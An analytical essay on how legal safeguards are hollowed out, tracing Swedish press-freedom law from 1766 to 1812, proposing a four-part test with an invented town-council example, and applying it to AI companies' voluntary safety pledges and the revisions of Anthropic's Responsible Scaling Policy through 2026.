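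The Act's legal effects are easier to identify. Until April 1774 a writer could still argue that the 1766 Act was in force and that he had broken none of its prohibitions, and an independent court might have agreed. The 1774 Act removed that defence. It also made printers share liability for some offences, which prepared the way for the ordinance of 1780. The coup had frightened political writers into silence, but that fear might have faded as the new regime settled in. The Act and its supplements gave writers and printers lasting reasons to be cautious.

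The Act also set out what writers could still discuss, which may have encouraged some to publish again. Anders Chydenius wrote his essay on shipping a few months after the Act came into force. The subject was sensitive for him because in 1766 his opponents had accused him of criticising a decision the Estates had already adopted. This time he could rely on the Act's clause about existing laws.

The preface shows how Chydenius understood that permission. He thanks the king for protecting his subjects' lives and property from special courts and commissions, and says that he writes "as befits a free Swedish man". He presents his aim as harmless, either to enlighten others or to be enlightened by them. He assures readers that Gustav III never looks unkindly on a man who speaks for his fellow citizens with such intentions. He tries to establish his own good intentions and the king's goodwill before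 he turns to shipping.

He did, however, publish a discussion of a royal decision. Nordin remarks that without the 1766 Act, people might even have considered the 1774 Act liberal, since it did not restore general prior censorship. He describes the development as two steps forward and one step back. That is a reasonable judgement of the 1774 text, but less so of the system after 1780, when printers had strong reason to refuse to print what the Act appeared to allow.

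### The repair of 1809 to 1812

Sweden restored press freedom only after it deposed King Gustav IV Adolf in 1809. Article 86 of the new constitution, adopted that year and in force until 1974, defined press freedom as every Swede's right to publish without obstacles imposed in advance by the public authorities. Only a lawful court could try a person for the contents of a publication, and it could punish that person only if the contents conflicted with a "clear law" made to preserve public order without holding back public enlightenment.

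These provisions dealt with most of the methods that Gustav III and his son had used. The ban on obstacles in advance ruled out permits like those of 1798. Only a court could now punish a writer or printer, and only under a clear law. People could still disagree about what public order required, but the king no longer had the final say.

In November 1809, the Riksdag's constitutional committee called press freedom one of the constitution's surest pillars. It explained that the new constitution gave the king the right to govern and gave the people no absolute right to act as a counterweight to him. The committee therefore thought it all the more important to have an informed public that could examine the government's actions, the effects of laws and the conduct of officials.

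A detailed press act followed in 1810. According to Nordin, it revived these principles from 1766: public access to official documents, the author's sole responsibility, the rule that only a breach of law is punishable, and a separate law for the press. This time press freedom had real constitutional status, which the drafters of 1766 had failed to obtain. The Riksdag made the act more conservative in 1812, and that version, with later amendments, lasted until 1949.

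### The power to withdraw newspapers

The revised act of 1812 left one large gap by allowing the court chancellor to withdraw a newspaper without a trial. The government used this power under Charles XIV John, king from 1818 to 1844, and Nordin mentions it as an example of state limits on press freedom after 1809. The power was hard to reconcile with article 86, because it also prevented future issues, whereas a court could punish only what a newspaper had already printed.

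Editors evaded it by publishing the same newspaper under a new title. The most famous case is *Aftonbladet* ("The Evening Paper"), a liberal daily that Lars Johan Hierta founded in Stockholm in 1830. After the government withdrew it in 1835, Hierta continued with *Det andra Aftonbladet* ("The Second Aftonbladet"), and more numbered titles followed after further withdrawals. The public could see from the numbers how often the government had tried to stop the paper. The government could stop a title, but Hierta kept his staff, press and readers.

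The Riksdag abolished the power in 1844. By then it had become awkward to defend, because it made the government look repressive without silencing its best-known target.

In 1853–1854, the government proposed to remove the press act's constitutional status. *Aftonbladet* replied in June 1854 that the real target was political discussion in the independent press rather than the scandal sheets. The proposal failed, and Sweden still regulates press freedom in a separate constitutional law.

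### Whether the name kept the idea alive

Nordin argues that even the nominal freedom after 1774 had some value, because it kept the memory of public debate alive through what he calls the "iron years" under Gustav IV Adolf, so that press freedom seemed a natural part of the new constitution in 1809. Some evidence supports this. Both kings justified their restrictions as a defence of press freedom against abuse, so they had to keep treating it as a good thing. When controls loosened after 1792, the idea soon reappeared in print. In 1793 Magnus Blix, a district judge critical of royal power, published a history of Sweden's changes of government in which he wrote that press freedom is never more necessary than just after such a change.

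However, the drafters of the 1810 act took their main principles from the 1766 Act rather than the king's version. The 1766 Act was in force for less than six years, but hundreds of pamphlets appeared under it, and Nordin himself calls it a beacon for the government's critics. Its memory might have survived just as well if Gustav III had openly abolished press freedom. It may even have been easier to demand that freedom back from a king who admitted taking it away.

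The king's use of the old name also confused later generations. In *Ett år med fritt ord*, Nordin quotes a 1995 Swedish school textbook that lists press freedom among Gustav III's reforms.

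## What counts as hollowing out a safeguard

The textbook's mistake is understandable, since Gustav III did issue a press freedom law and took most of its wording from the 1766 act. But a different party now decided what those words allowed, so a definition of hollowing out has to start with discretion.

### Three powers over a rule

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated several meanings of "discretion" in his 1967 essay *The Model of Rules*. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because he must judge who has the most experience, but he has a standard to follow and can get it wrong. Dworkin also called discretion weak when it means only that nobody can reverse an official's decision, such as an umpire's ruling on whether a runner reached base before the ball. The rules of baseball still bind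 the umpire. If the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men, the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense, and others may call his choice stupid or spiteful but cannot say that he disobeyed.

A safeguard is at risk when the party it restrains also has the final say on how it applies, not merely when it requires judgement, as almost every rule does. In Dworkin's terms, that party's discretion is still weak because the standard remains, but it can become strong in practice. H. L. A. Hart described this change in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a scorer in a game. The scorer's rulings can be final while the scoring rule still binds him, and the game survives a few bad calls. But if he stops following the rule and the players accept whatever score he announces, they are playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". The risk is greater when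 a party rules on its own obligations, because Hart's scorer belongs to neither team.

An imaginary town council shows how a restrained party can get into this position. The council has bound itself not to fell any tree in the public park unless the tree is diseased, and it must pay a fine if it breaks the rule. Three different powers could free it:

- With amendment power, the council could change "diseased" to "diseased or inconvenient".
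- With the power to judge whether a case meets the rule's conditions, it could leave the wording alone and have its own gardener certify healthy trees as diseased.
- With the power to choose whether to enforce the rule, it could admit that a tree was healthy and tell its lawyers not to pursue the fine.

Amendment is the easiest of these to detect, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. A false certificate is harder to expose once the tree is gone, and a decision not to enforce may leave no document. A council that cannot change the wording may therefore get the same result less noticeably by controlling the certificates or the fines. Under the 1774 Act, Gustav III held all three powers.

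### A four-part test

A party has hollowed out a safeguard when all of these conditions hold:

1. The safeguard keeps its name and most of its text.
2. The party it should restrain gains the power to amend it, to judge whether a case meets its conditions, or to choose whether to enforce it.
3. Outcomes stop depending on the text.
4. The surviving name still reassures people.

The test counts how many words of the original text survive, regardless of their effect, because readers can easily miss a small edit that reverses what a long document does.

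It is harder to establish whether outcomes depend on the text. An observer can compare cases that are alike under the rule but differ in what the restrained party wants. If the council fells healthy trees where it plans a car park and spares equally healthy trees elsewhere, its decisions can be predicted from its plans but not from the word "diseased". The observer needs a series of such decisions, because a single bad one is weak evidence.

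Whether a safeguard reassures depends on what other people believe about it. Residents may stop attending planning meetings because they believe the rule protects the park. If the rule has stopped working, they have lost its protection whether or not they know it, but they have no reason to look for another safeguard while they believe the rule still works.

The test leaves out motive, so it would cover a council that acquired the power to certify trees through a sensible cost-saving reform and only later found that power convenient. Leaving out motive makes the test easier to apply, since motives are hard to prove, but it also puts careless officials in the same class as cunning ones.

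### Repeal, breach, weak drafting and revision

Four other things can happen to a safeguard that look similar from a distance.

| | Name and most of the text remain | Restrained party gains a power | Outcomes stop depending on the text | Name still reassures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollowing out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeal | No | Irrelevant | Yes | No |
| Open breach | Yes | No | In the cases of breach | Less after each breach |
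| Weak drafting from the start | Yes | No, it already had one | They never depended on it | Often |
| Honest revision | Usually | No | No | Yes, with reason |

James Madison, one of the main framers of the United States Constitution, worried that legislatures would openly break written limits on their power. In *Federalist No. 48*, a newspaper essay of February 1788, he called such limits "parchment barriers" and doubted that they would hold a legislature back. He took part of his evidence from Pennsylvania, where the Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the government had kept to the state constitution. The council found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider, violated the right to trial by jury, and changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed. The council could list these breaches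 because the legislature had not taken control of what the rules meant.

In a letter to Thomas Jefferson of 17 October 1788, Madison explained what a written right can do even when rulers break it. Under a monarchy, he thought, a charter of rights gives people a standard for judging the ruler's acts and a signal to unite against him. He expected less of it in a republic, where the majority that violates a right is also the force that would have to defend it. Hollowing out a charter interferes with the signal, because a king who decides what the charter means never has to break it so plainly that his subjects agree he has broken it.

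Madison came close to this point in the *Federalist* essay. He observed that the limits of a legislature's powers are so uncertain that it can "mask, under complicated and indirect measures" its encroachments on the other branches. But most of his examples are violations that outsiders could still identify. He wanted each branch to have some constitutional control over the others, which would help against both dangers because a rival branch can contest an interpretation as well as a breach.

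A safeguard that was poorly drafted from the start is weak, but it has not been hollowed out. If the park rule had always let the council decide what "diseased" meant, the council gained no discretion later, and the residents never had the protection they imagined. We can only distinguish the two cases if we know how the safeguard worked at the beginning. This will matter for AI safety frameworks, which developers could rewrite from the day they published them.

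A weak text can also grow stronger. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen, describes how this happened with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which the US Congress created in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A political compromise left the provision extremely weak, more or less by design. But enforcement officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly, which produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. The discretion that strengthened this rule belonged to officials and judges, while the law's main targets were employers. The result of the four-part test therefore depends on who gains discretion, and not every increase in discretion counts as a loss.

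Honest revision is the hardest of the four to distinguish from hollowing out, because it can also reduce protection. The council may discover that its rule protects a healthy tree that is about to fall on the playground. It could add the words "or dangerous, in the opinion of an independent surveyor", then announce and explain the change. The park would lose some trees that the old rule protected, but the wording would still determine which ones. If the council instead tightened the wording to "incurably diseased" and moved the inspection to its own staff in the same amendment, the rule would look stricter but protect less.

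### Measuring the gap between text and practice

In their 2012 study *Sham Constitutions*, the law professors David Law and Mila Versteeg tried to measure how far constitutional rights exist mainly on paper. Law summarised the study in a blog post, *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012). They scored how far countries honoured three kinds of rights: personal integrity rights, such as freedom from torture; civil and political freedoms; and socioeconomic and group rights. Countries that promised many rights and failed to deliver them scored lowest. Sudan scored worst, followed closely by Zimbabwe. Uganda was not among the worst twenty-five, although a constitutional lawyer at Makerere University in Kampala had just called its constitution "an elaborate farce".

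A country that promises little scores fairly well on this measure, however badly it treats people. This would make it a poor measure of freedom, but it is useful for studying shams because it separates false promises from bad treatment in general.

A score of this kind cannot by itself show that a safeguard has been hollowed out. The same low score could come from a government that openly violates the constitution by torturing people, a clause that was useless from the start, or a president who has taken control of the courts that interpret the constitution. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what changed over time and who had the power to decide.

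Longer records help with the first of these needs. *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database* covers 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. Its four categories are basic human rights, civil rights, political rights, and property rights combined with the rule of law. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, who compiled it, find that democracies comply with their constitutions more than other states do, that military dictatorships comply least, and that compliance is better where the constitution allows a head of state or government to be dismissed for violating it. The dismissal clause may not cause the better compliance, since countries willing to adopt one may already have had more law-abiding leaders. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if rulers behave better when somebody else can judge and punish them.

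Adding more written safeguards may even backfire. *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2025) argues that a long list of rights can give a government excuses to ignore the ones it dislikes, which can erode protection in practice. The paper explores this idea with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, cross-country data from 1946 to 2018, and a case study. If its argument is right, a long list of rights gives a government discretion over which ones to enforce.

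### How old rules acquire new uses

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways institutions change gradually. In displacement, people replace old rules with new ones. In layering, they add new rules on top of the old, as when a government attaches a voucher scheme to an existing school system. In drift, conditions change and nobody updates the rules. In Japan, for example, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party benefited for years from electoral districts that it had neglected to redraw as voters moved to the cities. In conversion, the rules formally stay the same, but people exploit their ambiguity to use them for a new purpose.

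Mahoney and Thelen relate these kinds of change to whether defenders of the existing rules can block change and how much discretion the rules leave in interpretation or enforcement. They expect conversion where the defenders are weak and discretion is high. Strong defenders can usually block new interpretations as well as new texts, so those who want change must add rules around the old ones or let the old ones decay. This helps explain why Gustav III's coup in 1772 mattered so much to the press law of 1774, since it had removed everyone who could have blocked him.

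Conversion is the nearest established concept to hollowing out, but it covers any new use of an old institution, including harmless ones. Mahoney and Thelen's example is the YMCA, which changed over many years from a mainly religious mission into a broad community organisation without freeing anyone from a restraint. Conversion also requires the rules to stay formally the same, whereas the 1774 Act hollowed out safeguards largely through a few edits to the text. In their scheme, the Act would probably count as displacement because it replaced an earlier ordinance, even though it was nearly a copy.

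They also note that different US administrations have produced very different workplace safety results under the same laws, depending on how vigorously the responsible agency enforced them. Lenient enforcement weakens the safeguard and benefits an employer without giving it any power over the rule. The employer has hollowed out the safeguard only if it has also gained influence over the agency's decisions.

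Exploiting a loophole also differs from controlling what a rule means. Ato Onoma, another contributor to the same volume, describes "predators" who exploit the letter of a rule while violating its spirit. They can do this when a community lacks a shared understanding of what the rule is for. An exact amendment could stop them because they depend on the text, but a party that controls the text's meaning could reinterpret the amendment too.

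### Why the name survives

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered one explanation of why a powerful party would keep a rule it no longer obeys. They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal policies, departments and job titles because the outside world expects them, and that this brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work. When the formal structure gets in the way of the work, managers "decouple" it from daily practice. They keep it visible to outsiders, let staff carry on as before and discourage close inspection. Everyone involved assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

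This explains how people can be wrongly reassured without anyone lying. The council's press officer, the gardener and the residents could all sincerely believe that the tree policy works, because none of them compares the certificates with the trees. But Meyer and Rowan were explaining organisations in general, and the structures they describe may never have governed the work, so there may have been no protection to lose. Some decoupling is even useful, as when a head teacher quietly lets good teachers ignore a foolish directive.

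In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele described a more deliberate process in which elected leaders use their legal powers to dismantle the checks on them, one lawful step at a time. Her leading example is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010 and used it to write a new constitution. It also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which opened many senior posts for the government to fill. Other countries change retirement ages for ordinary reasons, so an observer looking at that measure alone could easily miss its effect.

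*On New Autocrats, Imitation and Flattery* (2021), a comment on the law blog Balkinization, discusses *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, a book by Rosalind Dixon and David Landau about how new autocrats copy the institutions of liberal democracies in order to undermine them. The comment calls this method "subversion through mimicry" and argues that autocrats would not bother to copy a model whose authority they did not recognise. This fits the Swedish king, who kept a liberal name for his law. However, autocratic legalism concerns the deliberate capture of a whole state by an autocrat, so it is less useful for understanding how an otherwise law-abiding body quietly takes over a single safeguard.

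Some rulers need the appearance of a safeguard more than others do. Law and Versteeg, in *Constitutional Variation Among Strains of Authoritarianism*, compare how openly dictatorships describe their power in their constitutions. Monarchs can rely on historical legitimacy and generals on force, while civilian dictators depend more on approval at home and abroad. They find that civilian regimes are the least candid. Gustav III was therefore unusual, because as a king he could have claimed his power openly but preferred to disguise it.

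### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented figures can show how a transfer of discretion changes behaviour even when the rule and the penalty stay the same. Suppose the council would gain 100 by felling a row of healthy trees for a car park, but would pay 400 in fines and repairs if someone found that it had broken the rule.

At first an outside inspector examines every felled tree, and the chance of such a finding is 50 per cent. The expected cost of the breach is half of 400, or 200. That is more than the gain of 100, so the council does not fell the trees.

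The council then gains the power to decide for itself what "diseased" means, while the rule and the fine stay the same. The chance of a finding falls to 10 per cent and the expected cost drops to 40, so the council is now 60 better off, on average, if it fells the trees.

The break-even chance of a finding is the gain divided by the cost of a finding, which is 100 / 400, or 25 per cent. The council breaks the rule only when the chance is below that figure, so a smaller transfer of discretion might have made no difference. If the chance had fallen only to 30 per cent, the expected cost would have been 120, more than the gain of 100, and the council would have left the trees standing.

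Control over enforcement can have the same effect as control over interpretation. Suppose the inspector still finds the breach half the time, but the council's lawyers act on only one finding in five. The chance of paying is then 50 per cent of 20 per cent, again 10 per cent. With the power to amend, the council could reduce that chance to zero by making it no longer a breach to fell the trees.

Raising the fine is a poor fix. If the town doubles the cost of a finding to 800, residents may think the rule has become much stricter, but with a 10 per cent chance of a finding, the expected cost is only 80 and the council still gains by breaking the rule. At that probability, the cost of a finding would have to exceed 1,000 to protect the trees.

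Under the inspector, the rule deterred any breach worth less than 200 to the council. Afterwards it deters only those worth less than 40, so the protection has disappeared for breaches worth between 40 and 200. Residents might not notice this for a long time, because the council still has no reason to fell a tree for a trivial convenience, and anyone who watches its everyday conduct will see it obeying the rule.

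The example assumes that the council cares only about money and weighs a risk by its average cost. Real officials also keep rules out of habit, conscience or concern for their reputation, and may comply even when they expect to gain money by breaking them. Madison put some hope in such motives because he thought solemnly declared rights could gradually become part of national feeling and so counteract "the impulses of interest and passion".

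### Unused discretion and emergencies

Suppose the council gains the power to certify diseased trees, and for ten years its gardener certifies them honestly. Under the four-part test, nobody has hollowed out the rule, because a tree's condition still determines whether the council fells it. But the rule has become much easier to hollow out, and the residents now depend on the council's goodwill.

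Some philosophers would say that the residents have already lost something. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person who lives under another's arbitrary power is unfree even if the other never uses it, as a slave is unfree under a kind master. This is a strong reason to object to the transfer of power when it happens, but a weaker reason to call the rule hollow, because the word would then apply equally to a council that fells healthy trees and one that does not.

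Ten good years may also be less reassuring than they look. In the invented example, a council that never stood to gain more than 40 from a breach would have behaved perfectly under either arrangement. The residents could learn nothing from its record about how it would treat an offer of 100.

A power can also affect outcomes without anyone visibly using it. If campaigners stop challenging the council's certificates because they expect to lose, the gardener never has to issue a false one under pressure, and weak cases pass unexamined. Swedish printers who refused manuscripts after 1780 did so because they feared prosecutions, most of which never took place. To establish that discretion has gone unused, an observer has to look at the people subject to it as well as the party that holds it.

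Using an emergency clause does not necessarily hollow out a safeguard. Suppose the park rule has always allowed the council to fell any tree in an emergency. After a storm, the council declares an emergency and removes twelve trees that are leaning over a footpath. It has used discretion, but it gained no new power, and the rule as written allowed the removals. Judging by this episode, the safeguard is working as its drafters intended.

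A clause that allows exceptions in a defined emergency may help a rule last longer, because people don't have to break the rule to respond. In his letter to Jefferson, Madison advised against absolute restrictions in matters where an emergency might override them. If a rebellion frightened both the people and the government, he wrote, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review a person's imprisonment. After repeated violations in extraordinary cases, the restrictions would "lose even their ordinary efficacy".

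The emergency clause can become a general power to fell trees even if its wording stays the same and the council remains sincere. The council may leave the emergency in force through the winter because more storms are likely, and then remove a tree that might come down in the next one. Each decision is defensible, and the councillors may believe in all of them. By spring they may be felling whatever they think best while still citing the emergency on every order. Their good faith may make them slower to notice the change. It is more useful to check whether the emergency has a fixed end, and whether somebody outside the council can examine each felling afterwards and rule against it.

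## AI developers' power to rewrite their own commitments

Nobody could fine AI companies for breaking their first joint safety pledges. Developers later turned some of these pledges into safety frameworks. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow their frameworks, but the developers can still rewrite them.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced eight voluntary commitments agreed with the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangers before release, and to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than any already on the market. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White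 House AI safety accord* describes a similar agreement that eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, made that September.

The companies promised to test their models, but they did not promise to hold back a model that did badly. They named no one to judge whether they had kept their commitments and set no penalty for breaking them. They said they intended to keep them until regulations on much the same issues came into force, but they set out no procedure for changing the commitments before then.

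Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and it could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

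In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the transparency promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March and published the first safety document on it about three weeks later. The company replied that it was honouring its commitments. Britain and South Korea, which hosted the summit, had given nobody the authority to decide who was right.

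The newest joint pledge, an accord on "super intelligence" that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, has the same weakness. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the companies' instructions: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

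These pledges fail the second condition of the four-part test for hollowing out, because the signatories gained no power they lacked when they signed. The pledges were weakly drafted from the start. The Seoul commitments include a real promise to withhold a model, but a company can escape it by changing its own threshold.

### How Anthropic changes its policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

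Anthropic's board of directors has always had to approve changes to the policy. It must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. The Trust cannot veto changes.

Anthropic's rule on giving notice of policy changes has become slightly weaker. In 2023 and 2024 the company committed to publishing any change before it took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows it to publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December.

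| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0–2.2 (October 2024 – May 2025) | Versions 3.0–3.4 (February – July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing or withholding a model | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Do not train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Approval of changes | Board, after consulting the Trust | The same | The same |
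| Notice of changes | Before they take effect | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |
| Main reason for the rewrite | First version | Fixed testing rules went out of date | A pause by one company might not make the world safer |

### More judgement under version 2

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept its central promise. The changelog described a more flexible approach "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with that commitment.

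But Anthropic changed how it would decide whether the promise applied. Version 1.0 relied on tests specified in advance, while version 2.0 required the company to make a case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and that a fixed test could miss a new danger or raise a false alarm.

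The same rewrite removed several numbers, including Version 1.0's sixfold buffer, which was meant to ensure that testing would detect warning signs well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic dropped this figure because it believed the science of testing could not yet support such precise predictions. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six.

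Anthropic had broken both rules in small ways before it changed them. In October 2024, it admitted on its policy page that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It had also replaced some of the specified tasks without updating the policy, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

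Anthropic might well have been right that rushing the tests made them worse. But the company that missed the deadline also assessed the harm from missing it and set a longer deadline. An outside body might have agreed to six months, or it might have told Anthropic to hire more testers.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and it split the threshold for automating AI research into two levels. These changes made the policy cover more dangers. But Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, saying that dangerous abilities did not arrive in neat groups.

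In May, version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for ASL-3. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers at this level did not depend much on theft. The change took effect eight days before the company launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for lowering the requirement just before having to meet it.

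Greenblatt's criticism has some merit, since a developer is most tempted to relax a standard just before it has to comply. The rest of the launch reflects better on Anthropic, which applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. A developer that had stopped caring about its own commitments would more likely have used that uncertainty to justify weaker safeguards.

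### Version 3.0 and the conditional pause

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. Anthropic no longer promised to stop whenever its own safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic's reason, which version 3.4 repeats, is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

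So the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It keeps a firm promise to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research), and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
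- Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. A company would feel the most pressure to cut corners in that situation, which is also the most likely one when several developers are releasing similar models. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, and in version 3.1 it clarified that it can pause whenever it sees fit, which it could have done without any policy.

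On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share listing that it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to plans such as ambitious security research and detailed logging of its AI development, but does not by itself stop the company from training or releasing a model.

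Under version 2.2, a model able to speed up AI progress dramatically would have needed protection against theft by a hostile state before Anthropic could deploy it or continue to more capable ones. A similar finding now mainly leads to plans and reports. The comparison is inexact, because the old rule applied to a particular model and the new determination rests partly on what Anthropic expects from future models.

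### What critics and the company said

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had also stated that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Still, he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

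A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* found this defence inadequate. No Anthropic staff member had told the critic that the policy was conditional on what other companies did. At most, staff had said it would change as the company learned more. The critic called the change "massive" and argued that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy in 2023 if it had meant one.

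Both accounts can be true. The warning was in the text, but a reader who wanted to know what Anthropic would do at a dangerous threshold would reasonably have remembered the promise to pause. Whether or not Anthropic meant to create that impression, it helped the company recruit people who cared about safety.

Other commentators credited Anthropic with openness. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was largely giving up hard commitments, but that officially breaking them now had more integrity than "silently breaking them later". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also saw value in a company being honest about what it could promise, but worried that competitors would use the change to excuse weakening their own policies.

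### Later changes, including stricter ones

Version 3 is stricter about disclosure than earlier versions. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar dangers anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted report that covers a highly capable model.

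Some of the four revisions since February went further in this direction. In April, version 3.2 let the Trust demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public report. But it also loosened a rule, so that at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, would see the complete report. Anthropic wanted to protect very sensitive information as it grew.

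The threshold for automated research changed twice in four months. Version 3.1 specified that AI had to double the rate of progress in AI abilities, not just researchers' productivity. Under Version 3.4, the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic reasoned that it wanted to detect AI improving itself at an ever faster rate, and that a steady trend might continue.

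That is a sensible distinction, but the revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date as of which Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed its models. The report concluded that the models had not crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had seen the private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. The public evidence does not show whether the earlier wording would have led to a different conclusion.

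Anthropic announced in November that it had reached the threshold, four months after editing it. This suggests that the company did not edit the threshold only to avoid reaching it.

### Did Anthropic hollow out its policy?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy fits the four-part test poorly. Anthropic kept the policy's name but replaced most of the text, and it announced the change publicly. It had the power to amend the policy from the first day, so it gained none with this version. The promise to pause was weakly drafted from the start, and Anthropic repealed it in 2026.

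Version 2.0 resembles the pattern more closely. It kept the policy's name and central promise, which people continued to rely on, while giving Anthropic more room to judge whether a model had reached a threshold. But there is no evidence that outcomes stopped depending on the policy's text, and the launch of Opus 4 suggests that they still did.

The policy could meet the third condition in the future. In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed a training run. Amodei, the company's chief executive, called these steps voluntary. They may protect people better than the old promise did, but if Anthropic pauses when it thinks best, a reader cannot predict the next pause from the policy.

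### The defence that knowledge grew

Early safety frameworks had to change. In 2023 developers had little experience testing models for dangerous abilities, and a policy that still relied on that year's tests would now be nearly useless. Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated research has "proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it wrote on its policy page that confirming a model had not reached an earlier form of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

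This defence works well for the changes to tests and definitions. It works less well for dropping the unconditional commitment to pause, because Anthropic's main argument concerned competitors, a problem that the company had foreseen from the beginning, by Karnofsky's account. Anthropic may have learned that governments and other developers were less willing to follow its example than it had hoped, which also counts as knowledge, but it had not discovered that the dangers were smaller.

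The need to revise commitments doesn't determine who should approve the revisions. Sweden's two-session rule of 1766 allowed amendments but delayed them. A developer could similarly publish any change that loosens a safeguard sixty days before it takes effect, except for urgent corrections. Anthropic could also let the Trust, which can already veto the choice of reviewers, veto such changes.

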